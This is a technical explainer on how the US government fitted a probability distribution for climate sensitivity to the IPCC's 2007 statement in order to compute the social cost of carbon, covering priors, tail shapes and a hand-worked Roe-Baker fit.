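# How the US Government Turned IPCC Climate-Sensitivity Ranges into a Probability Distribution for the Social Cost of Carbon, and What This Implies for an AI Risk Panel

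## What is the social cost of carbon, and why did it need a distribution for warming?

The social cost of carbon is the present dollar value of the damage caused by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. This damage includes poorer harvests, illness, flooded property and lost ecosystem services, and it continues for many decades. In 2010 the US government set common values for its agencies, with a central figure of $21 a tonne, so that they could compare the climate benefit of a new rule with its costs in dollars.

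To estimate the social cost of carbon, officials needed to know how strongly the planet warms as carbon dioxide builds up, which nobody knew exactly. The most authoritative summary came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. The IPCC gave a range and described in words how likely it was to contain the true value. The officials turned that description into a probability distribution, a curve that shows how probable each possible value is. They wanted a price in the first place because of American administrative law.

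### Executive Order 12866

President Bill Clinton signed *Executive Order 12866*, an instruction to federal agencies, on September 30, 1993. The order requires an agency to assess the costs and benefits of a rule it intends to make, and to go ahead only after a reasoned determination that the benefits justify the costs. If the rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, the agency must also quantify the costs and benefits as far as it can and send the analysis to a review office inside the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

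Clinton's order replaced one that Ronald Reagan issued in 1981. According to *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026), Reagan's order let agencies regulate only where benefits outweighed costs. Clinton's order uses a looser standard, that benefits "justify" costs, and makes room for effects that are hard to measure. It remains in force, although Fraas and colleagues argue that the second Trump administration has greatly changed how it works in practice, for instance by requiring agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one.

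A cost-benefit analysis can describe an effect that has no dollar value, but it can't include that effect in the total. For years, federal agencies at most described the harm from carbon dioxide without counting it. In 2006, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets fuel-economy standards, issued new ones for light trucks. It tightened the standard until the cost of a further improvement equalled the benefit. It put dollar values on saved fuel, ordinary air pollutants, crashes and noise, but not on carbon dioxide, arguing that published estimates varied too widely.

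Environmental groups and several states challenged the rule, and in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008) the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit found the omission arbitrary and capricious. Clinton's order gives nobody a right to sue, so the judges applied the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts review agency decisions. Commenters had proposed a range of figures to the agency, and several had recommended $50 per ton of carbon. The government's lawyer conceded that the range began at $3 but argued that the agency had assigned no value, which was different from assigning a value of zero. The judges rejected that distinction and wrote that the value, whatever it was, was "certainly not zero".

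After that ruling, an agency that left carbon emissions out of a cost-benefit analysis because their value was uncertain risked losing in court. But the judges had not said what value to use.

### From tonnes to dollars

Once an agency has a value for the social cost of carbon, it can estimate a rule's climate benefits mostly by multiplying. Suppose a rule on refrigerators avoids one million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2010 and another million in 2020. The government's central values for those years were $21 and $26 per tonne, so the climate benefits are $21 million and $26 million. The analyst then applies a discount rate, the yearly rate used to convert future sums to present value. At 3 percent, $26 million ten years away is worth 26 ÷ 1.03¹⁰, or about $19 million, today, which brings the total to about $40 million. If manufacturers must spend $30 million to comply and the rule has no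 other benefits, its benefits exceed its costs only if the analyst counts the avoided emissions.

Putting a price on carbon dioxide can determine whether a real rule's benefits exceed its costs. *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Use in U.S. Federal Rulemakings* (Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton, 2011) gives the example of the standards for cars and light trucks of model years 2012 to 2016. The technology would cost $345.9 billion, and the benefits other than avoided carbon dioxide came to $277.5 billion, a net loss of $68.4 billion. Pricing the avoided carbon dioxide added $176.7 billion in benefits, which produced a net gain of $108.3 billion. The example leaves out drivers' fuel savings, which the agencies put at more than $1.5 trillion, because researchers disagree about how far car buyers already take such savings into account. If those savings are counted in full, the rule's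 benefits exceed its costs even without a carbon price.

The multiplication treats every avoided tonne as equally valuable. That is reasonable when a rule barely changes the world's total emissions, but a policy large enough to change the course of global warming would also change the value of a tonne as it took effect.

The estimates also differ in their units. Older ones often gave the price per tonne of carbon, while the government's later figures are per tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the $50 per tonne of carbon that the commenters recommended is about $13.60 per tonne of carbon dioxide. NHTSA had confused the two units when it answered one of the commenters.

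### The scatter before 2010

Before 2008, according to Greenstone and colleagues, federal analyses put no value on cuts in carbon dioxide. Then several agencies began to do so separately. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010), the paper in which the government set out its common values, lists what they had used:

| Agency document | Dollars per tonne of CO2 |
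|---|---|
| Department of Transportation, final fuel-economy rule for model year 2011 | 2 (domestic) and 33 (global), with an alternative calculation at 80 |
| Department of Transportation, proposed rule of 2008 | 7 (domestic), with a range of 0 to 14 |
| Department of Energy, final rule of October 2008 | 0 to 20 (domestic) |
| Environmental Protection Agency, preliminary notice of 2008 | 40 or 68 (global), depending on the discount rate |

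Much of this was disagreement about what to count. A domestic value covers only harm inside the United States, while a global value covers harm everywhere. The Interagency Working Group later put the American share at 7 to 23 percent of the total, a range it called highly speculative. It chose the global value, arguing that US emissions do damage all over the world and that the United States cannot solve the problem alone. The gap between the Environmental Protection Agency's two figures comes instead from the discount rate, which is about 3 percent for the lower figure and about 2 percent for the higher one.

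In 2009 the administration began to replace these numbers with common ones. It first issued five interim global values, $55, $33, $19, $10 and $5 a tonne for emissions in 2007. Officials did no new modelling for them. They averaged published results at discount rates of about 3 and 5 percent to get $33 and $5, adjusted those two values for uncertainty about the discount rate to get $55 and $10, and took $19 as the midpoint between $5 and $33.

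### The working group and its three models

The Interagency Working Group produced the permanent values. The Council of Economic Advisers and the Office of Management and Budget, both part of the president's staff, convened it. The other members were the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Energy, Transportation and the Treasury, and four more White House offices that dealt with the environment, economic policy, energy and climate, and science. The GAO, Congress's auditor, later interviewed the participants. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2014) describes an informal group that decided by consensus and relied on existing academic work, with EPA staff running the calculations.

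Each published estimate rested on its author's own assumptions, so this time the group could not simply average them. Instead, it ran three integrated assessment models, which join a simple climate model to a simple economic one, on common inputs. In all three, emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which raises the temperature, which causes damage, measured as lost consumption. To price a tonne, the analyst runs the model once as a baseline, then runs it again with a small pulse of emissions added in a chosen year. The social cost of carbon is the difference in damage between the two runs, discounted to the year of the pulse, added up over every year to 2300 and divided by the size of the pulse.

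The models differ mainly in the last link, from temperature to damage:

- DICE, by William Nordhaus, is a model of world economic growth in which damage rises with the square of the warming and a loss in one year also reduces the investment that later income depends on.
- PAGE, which Chris Hope built in 1991 for European policymakers, works out damage region by region, treats the steepness of the damage curve as uncertain, and includes a chance of catastrophe that grows once warming passes a threshold.
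- FUND, by Richard Tol, adds up separate damages for eight sectors such as agriculture and health, counts the speed of warming as well as its size, and on its default settings shows a net benefit from warming of up to about 3 degrees.

The group gave the three models equal weight and left most of their workings as the modellers had them, but it set common assumptions for three inputs. It used five published scenarios for population, income and emissions, and counted each equally. It used discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent and reported the results separately because the rate has such a large effect. For example, $100 of damage a century from now is worth $5.20 today at 3 percent and 76 cents at 5 percent. The third input, the strength of the climate's response, was the only one for which the group specified a full probability distribution.

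### Climate sensitivity and the trouble with a best guess

That response is called equilibrium climate sensitivity, or ECS. It is the long-run rise in global average surface temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level, to roughly 550 parts per million. If ECS is 3 degrees Celsius, a world that stayed at that concentration would eventually become about 3 degrees warmer than it was before industry. ECS includes warming over a century or two of adjustment, but excludes the effects of much slower changes in the ice sheets. It is therefore a property of the climate and not a forecast for any particular date.

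An analyst in a hurry might take the most likely value of ECS, put it into the models and read off a price. There are two things wrong with this. One is that "most likely" is ambiguous when a distribution is lopsided. Take seven invented values for warming, all equally probable: 2, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 and 7.5 degrees. The mode, the value that occurs most often, is 2. The median, with as many values below it as above, is 3. The mean, the ordinary average, is 3.5. Now replace the 7.5 with 4.5. The mode and the median stay where they were, but the mean drops to about 3.1. Only the mean registers how bad the worst case is. (Analysts also speak of percentiles. There is a 95 percent chance that the truth lies at or below the 95th percentile, so only one chance in twenty that it lies above.)

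Lopsided distributions are normal in this field. *The social cost of carbon* (Tol, 2023) collected 6,340 published estimates from 224 papers. The most common values are below $50 per tonne of carbon, but a minority of very high estimates pulls the mean up to $184.

The other problem comes from the shape of the damage curve and would remain even if the distribution were symmetrical. Suppose that warming will be either 2 or 4 degrees, with equal probability, and that damage equals the square of the warming. Damage is then either 4 or 16, with an average of 10. Average warming is 3 degrees, which would cause damage of 9. An estimate based only on average warming therefore misses a tenth of the expected damage, even if that average is correct.

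For squared damage the gap has an exact size. If T is the warming,

average of T² = (average of T)² + variance of T,

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the example it is 1, and 10 = 9 + 1. Spread the two possibilities out to 1 and 5 degrees and the average temperature is still 3, but the variance is 4 and the average damage is 13. So uncertainty adds to expected damage without any change in the central estimate. The same holds, with a different formula, for any damage curve that bends upwards (mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality). On a straight line the gap disappears. Tol gives the upward bend, impacts that are "more than linear in climate change", as one reason why higher emissions and a higher climate sensitivity tend to raise published estimates. In DICE the exponent is 2, and in PAGE it ranges from 1 to 3.

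The same argument applies to the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from one extra tonne rather than the total damage. If damage rises with the square of warming, the harm from an extra tonne is proportional to how warm the world already is multiplied by how much warming the tonne adds. A higher ECS raises both, which suggests that the harm grows with the square of ECS. In practice the effect is weaker, because the oceans delay warming and discounting reduces the present value of later damage.

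Working group economists Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton explain in *Developing a Social Cost of Carbon for US Regulatory Analysis*, the journal version of their paper, that treating climate sensitivity as a distribution preserves the effect of the bend in the damage curves. The choice mattered most for DICE, whose standard version uses a single fixed value for each parameter. In every model, the group drew thousands of ECS values and averaged the resulting costs.

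An average calculated this way, however, depends heavily on the high end of the distribution, which is the part scientists know least about. Squaring the seven invented values gives an average damage of about 10.3 when the highest value is 4.5 degrees. When the highest is 7.5, the average is about 15.4, roughly 50% higher, and that one value accounts for more than half of the total damage. Both lists have the same median and six of their seven values between 2 and 4 degrees, so a scientist who reported only the middle of the range would describe them identically.

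## What exactly had the IPCC said about climate sensitivity?

The statement that the working group used comes from the IPCC's fourth assessment report, known as AR4, which the panel published in 2007. In the short version for officials, the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2007), it has four parts:

- ECS is likely to be between 2 and 4.5 degrees.
- The best estimate is about 3 degrees.
- ECS is very unlikely to be less than 1.5 degrees.
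- Values well above 4.5 degrees "cannot be excluded", but models agree less well with observations at those values.

The IPCC defines "likely" and "very unlikely" numerically but not "best estimate", and the wording varies within AR4. In a list of robust findings, the IPCC's *Equilibrium and Transient Climate Sensitivity* calls 3 degrees the "most likely value", which would make it the mode. The economist Martin Weitzman treated it as the median in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2010). None of the four parts mentions the mean.

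### The likelihood scale

The IPCC (2005) had issued guidance notes to AR4's authors so that they would all use the same words for the same probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% |
| Very likely | above 90% |
| Likely | above 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | below 33% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% |

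All but one of these terms set only a minimum or a maximum probability. Outcomes with a 67 percent chance and a 97 percent chance both meet the definition of "likely". The minimum is itself approximate, since the notes describe the boundaries as "fuzzy".

The table sets no upper limit on "likely", so the word doesn't rule out 97 percent. *The equilibrium sensitivity of the Earth's temperature to radiation changes*, a 2008 review by Knutti and Hegerl, who had helped draft the 2007 summary, also defines "likely" as more than 66 percent, with no upper limit. Weitzman made the natural assumption that anyone who believed in 97 percent would have picked a stronger word. He took "likely" to mean between 66 and 90 percent, and used 70 for his own calculations.

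### From the third report to the fourth

In the IPCC's third report, of 2001, Working Group I had put climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, the same range as in the first report in 1990. A committee of the US National Research Council had arrived at those numbers in 1979. They were expert judgements based mostly on how much climate models differed.

The 2001 report also called this range "likely", which readers could mistake for a statement of probability. According to a footnote in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2001), authors had used a set of such words "where appropriate" to express their confidence. But in Box 10.2 of AR4, the IPCC (2007) explained that for climate sensitivity "likely" had been used only in its everyday sense, with no probability attached. AR4 was therefore the first report to give a probability for the range. It also raised the bottom of the range from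 1.5 to 2 degrees and offered a best estimate.

Nobody can measure ECS directly, so researchers estimate it from things they can observe that depend on it. Box 10.2 brings together several ways of doing this.

One is to use the warming since the nineteenth century. Knutti and Hegerl set out the simple energy balance behind this method, which amounts to

ECS = 3.7 × warming so far ÷ (forcing − heat going into the ocean).

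Forcing is the net extra energy that the planet receives because of human activity, in watts per square metre. A doubling of carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts. AR4 put the warming at 0.76 degrees and the forcing at 1.6 watts, with a range of 0.6 to 2.4. If the ocean takes up 0.6 watts, a rough figure for illustration, subtracting that from the forcing leaves 1.0, and ECS is 3.7 × 0.76 ÷ 1.0, or 2.8 degrees. ECS falls to 1.6 degrees if the forcing is 2.4 watts and rises to 7 if it is 1.0. If the forcing is 0.6, the bottom of the range, the formula divides by zero and gives no finite answer.

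The forcing is uncertain mainly because of aerosols, fine particles in the air that cool the planet. If they have offset most of the warming from greenhouse gases so far, the modest warming of the past century is compatible with a very sensitive climate. This is why the six studies of the instrumental record that AR4 lists agree fairly well on the low end of the sensitivity range but hardly at all on the high end. Their 5th percentiles lie between 1.0 and 2.2 degrees. Their 95th percentiles start at 8.9 degrees, and one study found no upper limit.

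Volcanic eruptions offer a shorter test of climate sensitivity because they cool the planet for a few years. Models with a sensitivity near 3 degrees reproduce this cooling best, but the cooling after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991 is consistent with sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.2 degrees, and the cooling after El Chichón erupted in 1982 is consistent with 0.3 to 7.7 degrees.

Scientists have also estimated ECS from past climates. One study of the last ice age gave a range of 1.2 to 4.3 degrees, and another found a less than 7 percent chance that ECS exceeds 6 degrees. The results differed partly because the studies used models that responded differently to ice-age conditions. Reconstructions of the past several centuries gave a range of 1.2 to 8.6 degrees.

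The remaining evidence comes from climate models. Three studies varied the uncertain settings in one model and compared each version with today's climate ("model climatology"). They found a most likely value of about 3.2 degrees and little chance of a value below 2. All three used versions of the same model, as Knutti and Hegerl point out, so they may share its errors. AR4 also compared 18 models from around the world, whose sensitivities average 3.26 degrees. A normal distribution fitted to them has a 5 to 95 percent range of 2.1 to 4.4 degrees. But these are the models that research centres happened to have built, and nobody chose them to represent the full range of possibilities.

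To get from this collection to "likely between 2 and 4.5", the IPCC had to weigh two opposing considerations. Most studies ignored the chance that their model's basic structure was wrong, so their ranges were probably too narrow. But several largely independent methods pointed to similar values, which was a reason to narrow the range. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves had combined three of the methods mathematically and found a less than 5 percent chance that ECS exceeds 4.5 degrees. The IPCC (2007) cited their result in its chapter on observations, but warned that such a calculation is overconfident if the methods are less independent than assumed. The final range was set by expert judgement rather than by a formula.

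### Figure 9.20

Figure 9.20 in IPCC (2007) plots eight probability curves for climate sensitivity on one set of axes. Seven come from instrumental data and one from temperature reconstructions. Each curve peaks at a moderate value and has a tail that stretches to the right, and all of them stop at 10 degrees.

The curves stop at 10 degrees because the IPCC (2007) cut them off there. The original studies had used different ranges of values, many of which did not go beyond 10 degrees. To make the curves comparable, the IPCC set the probability above 10 degrees to zero and scaled up the rest of each curve until it again summed to one. If a study had put 8 percent of its probability above 10 degrees, the IPCC would divide the probabilities below 10 by 0.92, and the new 95th percentile would be the old 87th. This made a real difference for some studies. David Frame and colleagues, for example,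 had found a 95th percentile of 11.8 degrees, which is above the cutoff.

The curves in Figure 9.20 also all start from a uniform prior, which treats every value of ECS in the chosen range as equally probable. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a distribution that describes what is plausible before the data come in, and researchers then use the data to update it. A uniform prior is less neutral than it may look, because one from 0 to 10 degrees gives a 30 percent chance to values above 7 and only a 20 percent chance to values between 2 and 4.

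AR4 lists the results that three teams obtained under different priors: Frame and colleagues, Chris Forest and colleagues, and Piers Forster and Jonathan Gregory.

| Study | 5 to 95% range, uniform prior on ECS | 5 to 95% range, another prior |
|---|---|---|
| Forest and colleagues | 2.1 to 8.9 | 1.9 to 4.7 (expert opinion) |
| Frame and colleagues | 1.2 to 11.8 | 1.2 to 5.2 (uniform in short-term warming) |
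| Forster and Gregory | 1.2 to 14.2 | 1.0 to 4.1 (uniform in the strength of feedbacks) |

The lower ends barely change, but the upper ends fall by about half or more, so much of the long tail in the figure comes from the prior.

Annan objected to the uniform priors in *IPCC AR4 comments*, a 2007 post on the blog julesandjames. The IPCC said it used them to make the studies comparable. Annan replied that a curve drawn for comparison need not describe what any sensible researcher believes, so economists should not use such curves in their analyses. Annan had a stake in the matter as co-author of the rival estimate with a short tail, but the arithmetic is right, and AR4 itself acknowledges that uniform priors generally favour high values. The alternative is to build a prior from experts' opinions, but experts already know how much the world has warmed, so this may count the same evidence twice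 and make the range too narrow.

### What the panel declined to say

The 2005 guidance notes describe six levels of precision, and authors were to use the most precise level they felt the evidence supported. At the first level, they explain only what influences a trend whose direction is unknown. At the fifth, they give the likelihood of an outcome, using the scale above. At the sixth, they give a full probability distribution, or at least its 5th and 95th percentiles. AR4 went only as far as the fifth level for climate sensitivity.

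In its technical summary, the IPCC (2007) explained why it did not combine studies of climate sensitivity into a single probability distribution. The studies rested on different assumptions, and it knew of no well-established way to merge them. It also could not give a 95th percentile or a "very likely" range, because too little evidence constrained the high values. Some studies did not rule out 6 degrees or more. A table of the warming to expect if greenhouse gases level off at various concentrations has the same gap. For each concentration, it gives a best estimate, a likely range and a value that warming will very likely exceed, but no value that warming will very likely stay below.

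The IPCC had come closer to a combined curve in a draft of Box 10.2, where it plotted the average of the individual distributions alongside the distributions themselves. The published figure has only the individual distributions.

The IPCC did set an upper limit for the transient climate response, which is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1 percent a year. IPCC (2007) gave a range of 1 to 3 degrees, with a 10 percent chance of a value on either side. The transient response is easier to estimate because a more sensitive climate also takes longer to reach its final temperature. Early on, a world with an ECS of 6 degrees has therefore warmed less than twice as much as one with an ECS of 3.

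Readers could still work out an upper figure themselves. Weitzman looked up the 95th percentile in each of 22 distributions that AR4 cites and found a median of 6.4 degrees. That figure describes the literature fairly, but it doesn't replace the missing percentile, because many of the studies use the same temperature record and the median doesn't reflect which ones are better.

### Which distributions fit the statement?

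The IPCC's statements allow the probability of an ECS above 4.5 degrees to be anything from just over 0 to about 34 percent. The IPCC gave the range from 2 to 4.5 degrees a probability of more than 66 percent, which leaves less than 34 percent for values below 2 and above 4.5 combined. It did not say how this remainder was divided, except that values below 1.5 had a probability of less than 10 percent. Almost all of the remainder could lie between 1.5 and 2 degrees, or almost all of it could lie above 4.5.

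The phrase "cannot be excluded" hardly narrows down the probability that climate sensitivity is above the range. That probability can't be exactly zero, but it could be one in a million. Annan called the wording "deliberately meaningless". Weitzman's stricter reading of "likely" doesn't raise the minimum either. It requires at least 10 percent of the probability to lie outside the range, but all of that could be below the range.

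Here are two invented distributions that fit all four parts of the statement, with the probability spread evenly inside each band:

| ECS in degrees | Short tail | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3% | 2% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 8% | 6% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 17% | 16% |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 52% | 42% |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | 19% | 10% |
| Above 4.5 | 1% (up to 5.5) | 24% (up to 10) |

The range from 2 to 4.5 degrees has 88 percent of the probability in the first distribution and 68 percent in the second, so both fit the IPCC's statement even on Weitzman's reading. Both peak in the band around 3 degrees, and their medians are 2.9 and 3.1. But the 95th percentile is 4.3 degrees in the first and 8.9 in the second, and the mean is 2.9 degrees in the first and 3.9 in the second. If damage equals the square of the warming, as in the earlier example, average damage is 9.2 in the first and more than twice that, 19.7, in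 the second. Two thirds of the 19.7 comes from sensitivities above 4.5 degrees.

Neither tail is far-fetched. The short one resembles Annan and Hargreaves's result, and the long one has the same 95th percentile that Forest and colleagues found with a uniform prior.

Even if the probability of a sensitivity above 4.5 degrees were known, the probabilities of much higher values would depend on the shape of the distribution's tail. Weitzman compared a normal, a lognormal and a Pareto distribution, each with a 50 percent chance of a value above 3 degrees and a 15 percent chance of a value above 4.5. The normal tail falls very quickly, the lognormal tail more slowly, and the Pareto tail only as a power of the temperature. The chance of exceeding 6 degrees is 1.9 percent with the normal distribution, 3.8 percent with the lognormal and 6.4 percent with the Pareto. The chance of exceeding 10 degrees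 is about one in 1.4 million with the normal, one in 1,000 with the lognormal and one in 70 with the Pareto.

The IPCC's statement sets no upper limit on the mean. If we move 1 percent of the probability in either of the table's distributions from 3 degrees to 103, the mean rises by one degree and the distribution still fits the statement. Moving it to 1,003 degrees instead raises the mean by ten. Such values are physically impossible, but the IPCC's wording doesn't exclude them.

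A similar problem arises even when nobody puts in absurd numbers by hand. Under Weitzman's Pareto curve, the average warming and the average squared warming are both finite. But the curve's density falls roughly as the temperature to the power of −3.97. If damage rises with the cube of warming, the steepest case in PAGE, each temperature's contribution to expected damage falls only as the power −0.97, and these contributions add up to infinity.

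An upper limit on ECS rules out an infinite mean but still leaves a wide range of possible means. If ECS can't exceed 10 degrees and its median is 3, the mean can be anywhere between about 2.2 and 5.6 degrees. The IPCC's statement gave neither an upper limit nor a shape for the tail, so an economist who needed one number had to get both from somewhere else.

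## How did the working group fit a distribution to the statement?

The working group took the shape of its distribution from a 2007 paper in *Science* and set the upper limit at 10 degrees, where the curves in AR4's graph stop. It then adjusted the curve until its middle matched the IPCC's statement. The resulting distribution has a median of 3 degrees, a mean of 3.5 and a 95th percentile of 7.14.

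In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe, 2007), University of Washington earth scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker asked why studies with very different methods kept producing curves with the same long upper tail. They traced the tail to the way feedbacks amplify warming.

### From feedbacks to climate sensitivity

If carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled and only temperature responded, the planet would warm by about 1.2°C. But warming also causes changes that add more warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and a warmer ocean has less ice to reflect sunlight. Scientists call these changes feedbacks because the warming they add causes more of the same changes.

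The feedback factor, f, measures their combined strength. If f is 0.6, the first 1.2 degrees leads to another 0.72 (60 percent of 1.2), which leads to another 0.43, then 0.26, and so on. The additions shrink, and the total approaches 3 degrees. There is a shortcut to this sum, because the total warming equals the first 1.2 degrees plus f times the total:

ECS = 1.2 + f × ECS, and therefore ECS = 1.2 ÷ (1 − f).

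A negative f means the feedbacks dampen the warming. If f is 1 or more, each addition is at least as large as the one before, so the warming never levels off and the formula gives no meaningful answer. Roe and Baker call this runaway growth in the supplement to *Why is climate sensitivity so unpredictable?*.

The separate feedbacks add up to f. Roe and Baker quote estimates from two sets of climate models, one analysed by Colman and the other by Soden and Held. The number after each ± sign is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which here measures how much the models differ.

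| Feedback | Colman | Soden and Held |
|---|---|---|
| Water vapour, with the change of temperature with height | 0.42 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Clouds | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.12 |
| Reflection of sunlight by the surface | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.02 |
| Total f | 0.70 ± 0.14 | 0.62 ± 0.13 |

Water vapour causes most of the amplification, but most of the uncertainty comes from clouds. The formula converts the two totals to sensitivities of 4.0 and 3.2 degrees.

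### Why a symmetric error becomes a lopsided one

Equal steps in f produce larger and larger steps in ECS:

| f | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECS in degrees | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |

If f is equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 0.8, its distribution is symmetrical around 0.6, but the resulting distribution of ECS is skewed toward high values. Half of the probability lies between 2 and 3 degrees, and the other half is spread between 3 and 6. The median is 3 degrees and the mean is 3.3.

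Roe and Baker assumed that f follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The National Academies' *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016), a review that expert advisers wrote for the government, notes that many other symmetric distributions of f would also produce a long upper tail.

To get from the bell curve for f to a curve for ECS, we need to know how much of the f axis corresponds to a small stretch of the ECS axis. Call the sensitivity T. Since f = 1 − 1.2 ÷ T, a narrow interval around T corresponds to an interval of f that is 1.2 ÷ T² times as wide. Both intervals must contain the same probability, so the density of ECS is

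p(T) = (1.2 ÷ T²) × (1 ÷ (s√(2π))) × exp(−(1 − m − 1.2 ÷ T)² ÷ (2s²)),

where m is the mean of f and s is its standard deviation. Everything after the first bracket is the height of the bell curve at f = 1 − 1.2 ÷ T. The first bracket does the stretching. It equals 0.3 at 2 degrees but only 0.019 at 8 degrees, so the same slice of probability for f covers sixteen times as many degrees there and lies a sixteenth as thick.

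This is the Roe-Baker distribution. Two of its properties matter for the fit. First, its median is always 1.2 ÷ (1 − m), whatever the value of s, because the formula maps the median of the bell curve to the median of the new distribution. Second, its upper tail falls very slowly. As T grows, f approaches 1, where the bell curve has a fixed height above zero, so the probability density eventually falls only as fast as the factor 1.2 ÷ T².

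This tail is fatter than that of Weitzman's Pareto curve, which had a finite average warming. In the Roe-Baker distribution, each temperature's contribution to the mean shrinks only as T × 1 ÷ T², or 1 ÷ T, and the contributions add up to infinity. So an economist can't use the distribution until someone sets an upper limit.

Based on their formula, Roe and Baker expected better knowledge of clouds and other processes to do little to narrow the range for ECS, and they predicted that the next IPCC report would give a similar one. For example, with a mean f of 0.65, the value in their illustrations, and a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance that ECS lies between 4.5 and 8 degrees is 18 percent. Halving the standard deviation to 0.1 leaves that chance at 18 percent. But it shrinks the part of the bell curve that implies more than 8 degrees, or a runaway, from 16 percent to 2 percent.

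The formula also assumes that f stays the same as the planet warms. In their supplement, Roe and Baker checked what would happen if it didn't. A warmer planet radiates heat more effectively, and the water-vapour feedback weakens somewhat. Together these effects lower f by about 0.003 for each degree of warming. To remove the skew, f would have to fall by about 0.15 per degree, roughly fifty times as much.

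The supplement also connects the formula to the dispute over priors. A uniform prior on f, combined with evidence about f that has a normal error, gives the same curve. A uniform prior on ECS, as in AR4's graph, removes the factor 1.2 ÷ T² from the density. The density then levels off at high temperatures instead of falling towards zero, which makes the tail even fatter.

### Three constraints and four candidates

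The Interagency Working Group consulted several lead authors of the AR4 chapter that contains the statement, although its account of the choice doesn't name them or report their advice. It then selected four types of distribution and fitted each to three constraints, which it attributed to the IPCC:

- The median is 3 degrees.
- The probability that ECS lies between 2 and 4.5 degrees is two-thirds.
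- There is no probability below 0 or above 10 degrees.

The candidates were the Roe-Baker distribution and three standard ones, the log-normal, gamma and Weibull. If ECS has a log-normal distribution, its logarithm follows a bell curve. Gamma and Weibull distributions are flexible humped curves that analysts often use for quantities that can't be negative, such as waiting times. All four distributions have two adjustable numbers. The median and the two-thirds probability determine both numbers, and the third constraint sets where the curve is cut off.

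| Curve | Chance of ECS below 1.5 | Chance of 2 to 4.5 | Mode | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe-Baker | 1.3% | 66.7% | 2.34 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 5.86 | 7.14 |
| Log-normal | 5.0% | 66.7% | 2.52 | 3.00 | 3.28 | 5.14 | 5.97 |
| Gamma | 7.0% | 66.7% | 2.65 | 3.00 | 3.19 | 4.93 | 5.59 |
| Weibull | 10.2% | 66.7% | 2.90 | 3.00 | 3.07 | 4.69 | 5.17 |

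The working group fitted all four distributions to the same median and likely range, but they differ in the tails. The 95th percentile of the Roe-Baker distribution is almost 2 degrees higher than that of the Weibull.

The group's table doesn't show how each curve divides the third of the probability that lies outside 2 to 4.5 degrees, but we can calculate it. The Weibull curve puts about 21 percent below 2 degrees and 13 percent above 4.5. The Roe-Baker curve puts about 13 percent below and 21 percent above. The log-normal curve puts a sixth on each side, because 3 is one and a half times 2 and 4.5 is one and a half times 3. The IPCC had not said how to divide this third, so the split depended on which curve the group chose.

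The group didn't use the IPCC's 10 percent limit on the probability of values below 1.5 degrees as a constraint. Three of the curves satisfy it anyway, and the Weibull slightly exceeds it.

The upper limit matters most for the Roe-Baker curve. Without a limit, fewer than 1 percent of the log-normal's values would lie above 10 degrees. *Climate Response Uncertainty and the Expected Benefits of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions* (2008), by EPA staff members Newbold and Daigneault, shows how much a limit can matter. They set a gamma, a log-normal and a Roe-Baker curve to the same median of 3 degrees and 95th percentile of 10 degrees. Then they calculated how much consumption people should be willing to give up today to secure one extra unit of consumption in a hundred years.

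If warming is certain to be 3 degrees, the answer is about 0.02 units. When Newbold and Daigneault allowed warming of up to 10,000 degrees, the gamma curve still gave 0.02, but the log-normal gave 8 followed by 40 zeros and the Roe-Baker curve gave 5 followed by 64 zeros. With the limit lowered to 50 degrees, both of those answers fell back to 0.02. Their damage function was mild, in that 3 degrees of warming reduced consumption by only 2.5 percent after a century. With steeper damages, the curves would diverge at lower temperatures. These results show why nobody could run the economic models on a Roe-Baker distribution without a cutoff.

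### Working the fit by hand

Anyone can reproduce the group's fit with a table of the normal distribution. The first step is to convert the temperatures in the constraints to values of f, using f = 1 − 1.2 ÷ ECS. Sensitivities of 2, 3, 4.5 and 10 degrees become 0.40, 0.60, 0.733 and 0.88.

Without a cutoff, both constraints would be easy to meet. A mean of 0.60 for f gives a median ECS of 3 degrees, and a standard deviation of about 0.169 puts two-thirds of the bell curve between 0.40 and 0.733. But about 5 percent of this curve lies above 0.88. If we cut that part off and scale up the rest, which statisticians call truncation, the median drops to 2.9 degrees and the share in the likely range rises to 70 percent, so the curve no longer meets either constraint.

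To compensate, the original bell curve has to sit a little higher and be a little wider. A mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.184 work well:

| ECS | f | Share of the bell curve below f | Share after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 45.7% | 49.6% |
| 4.5 | 0.733 | 73.1% | 79.4% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 92.1% | 100% |

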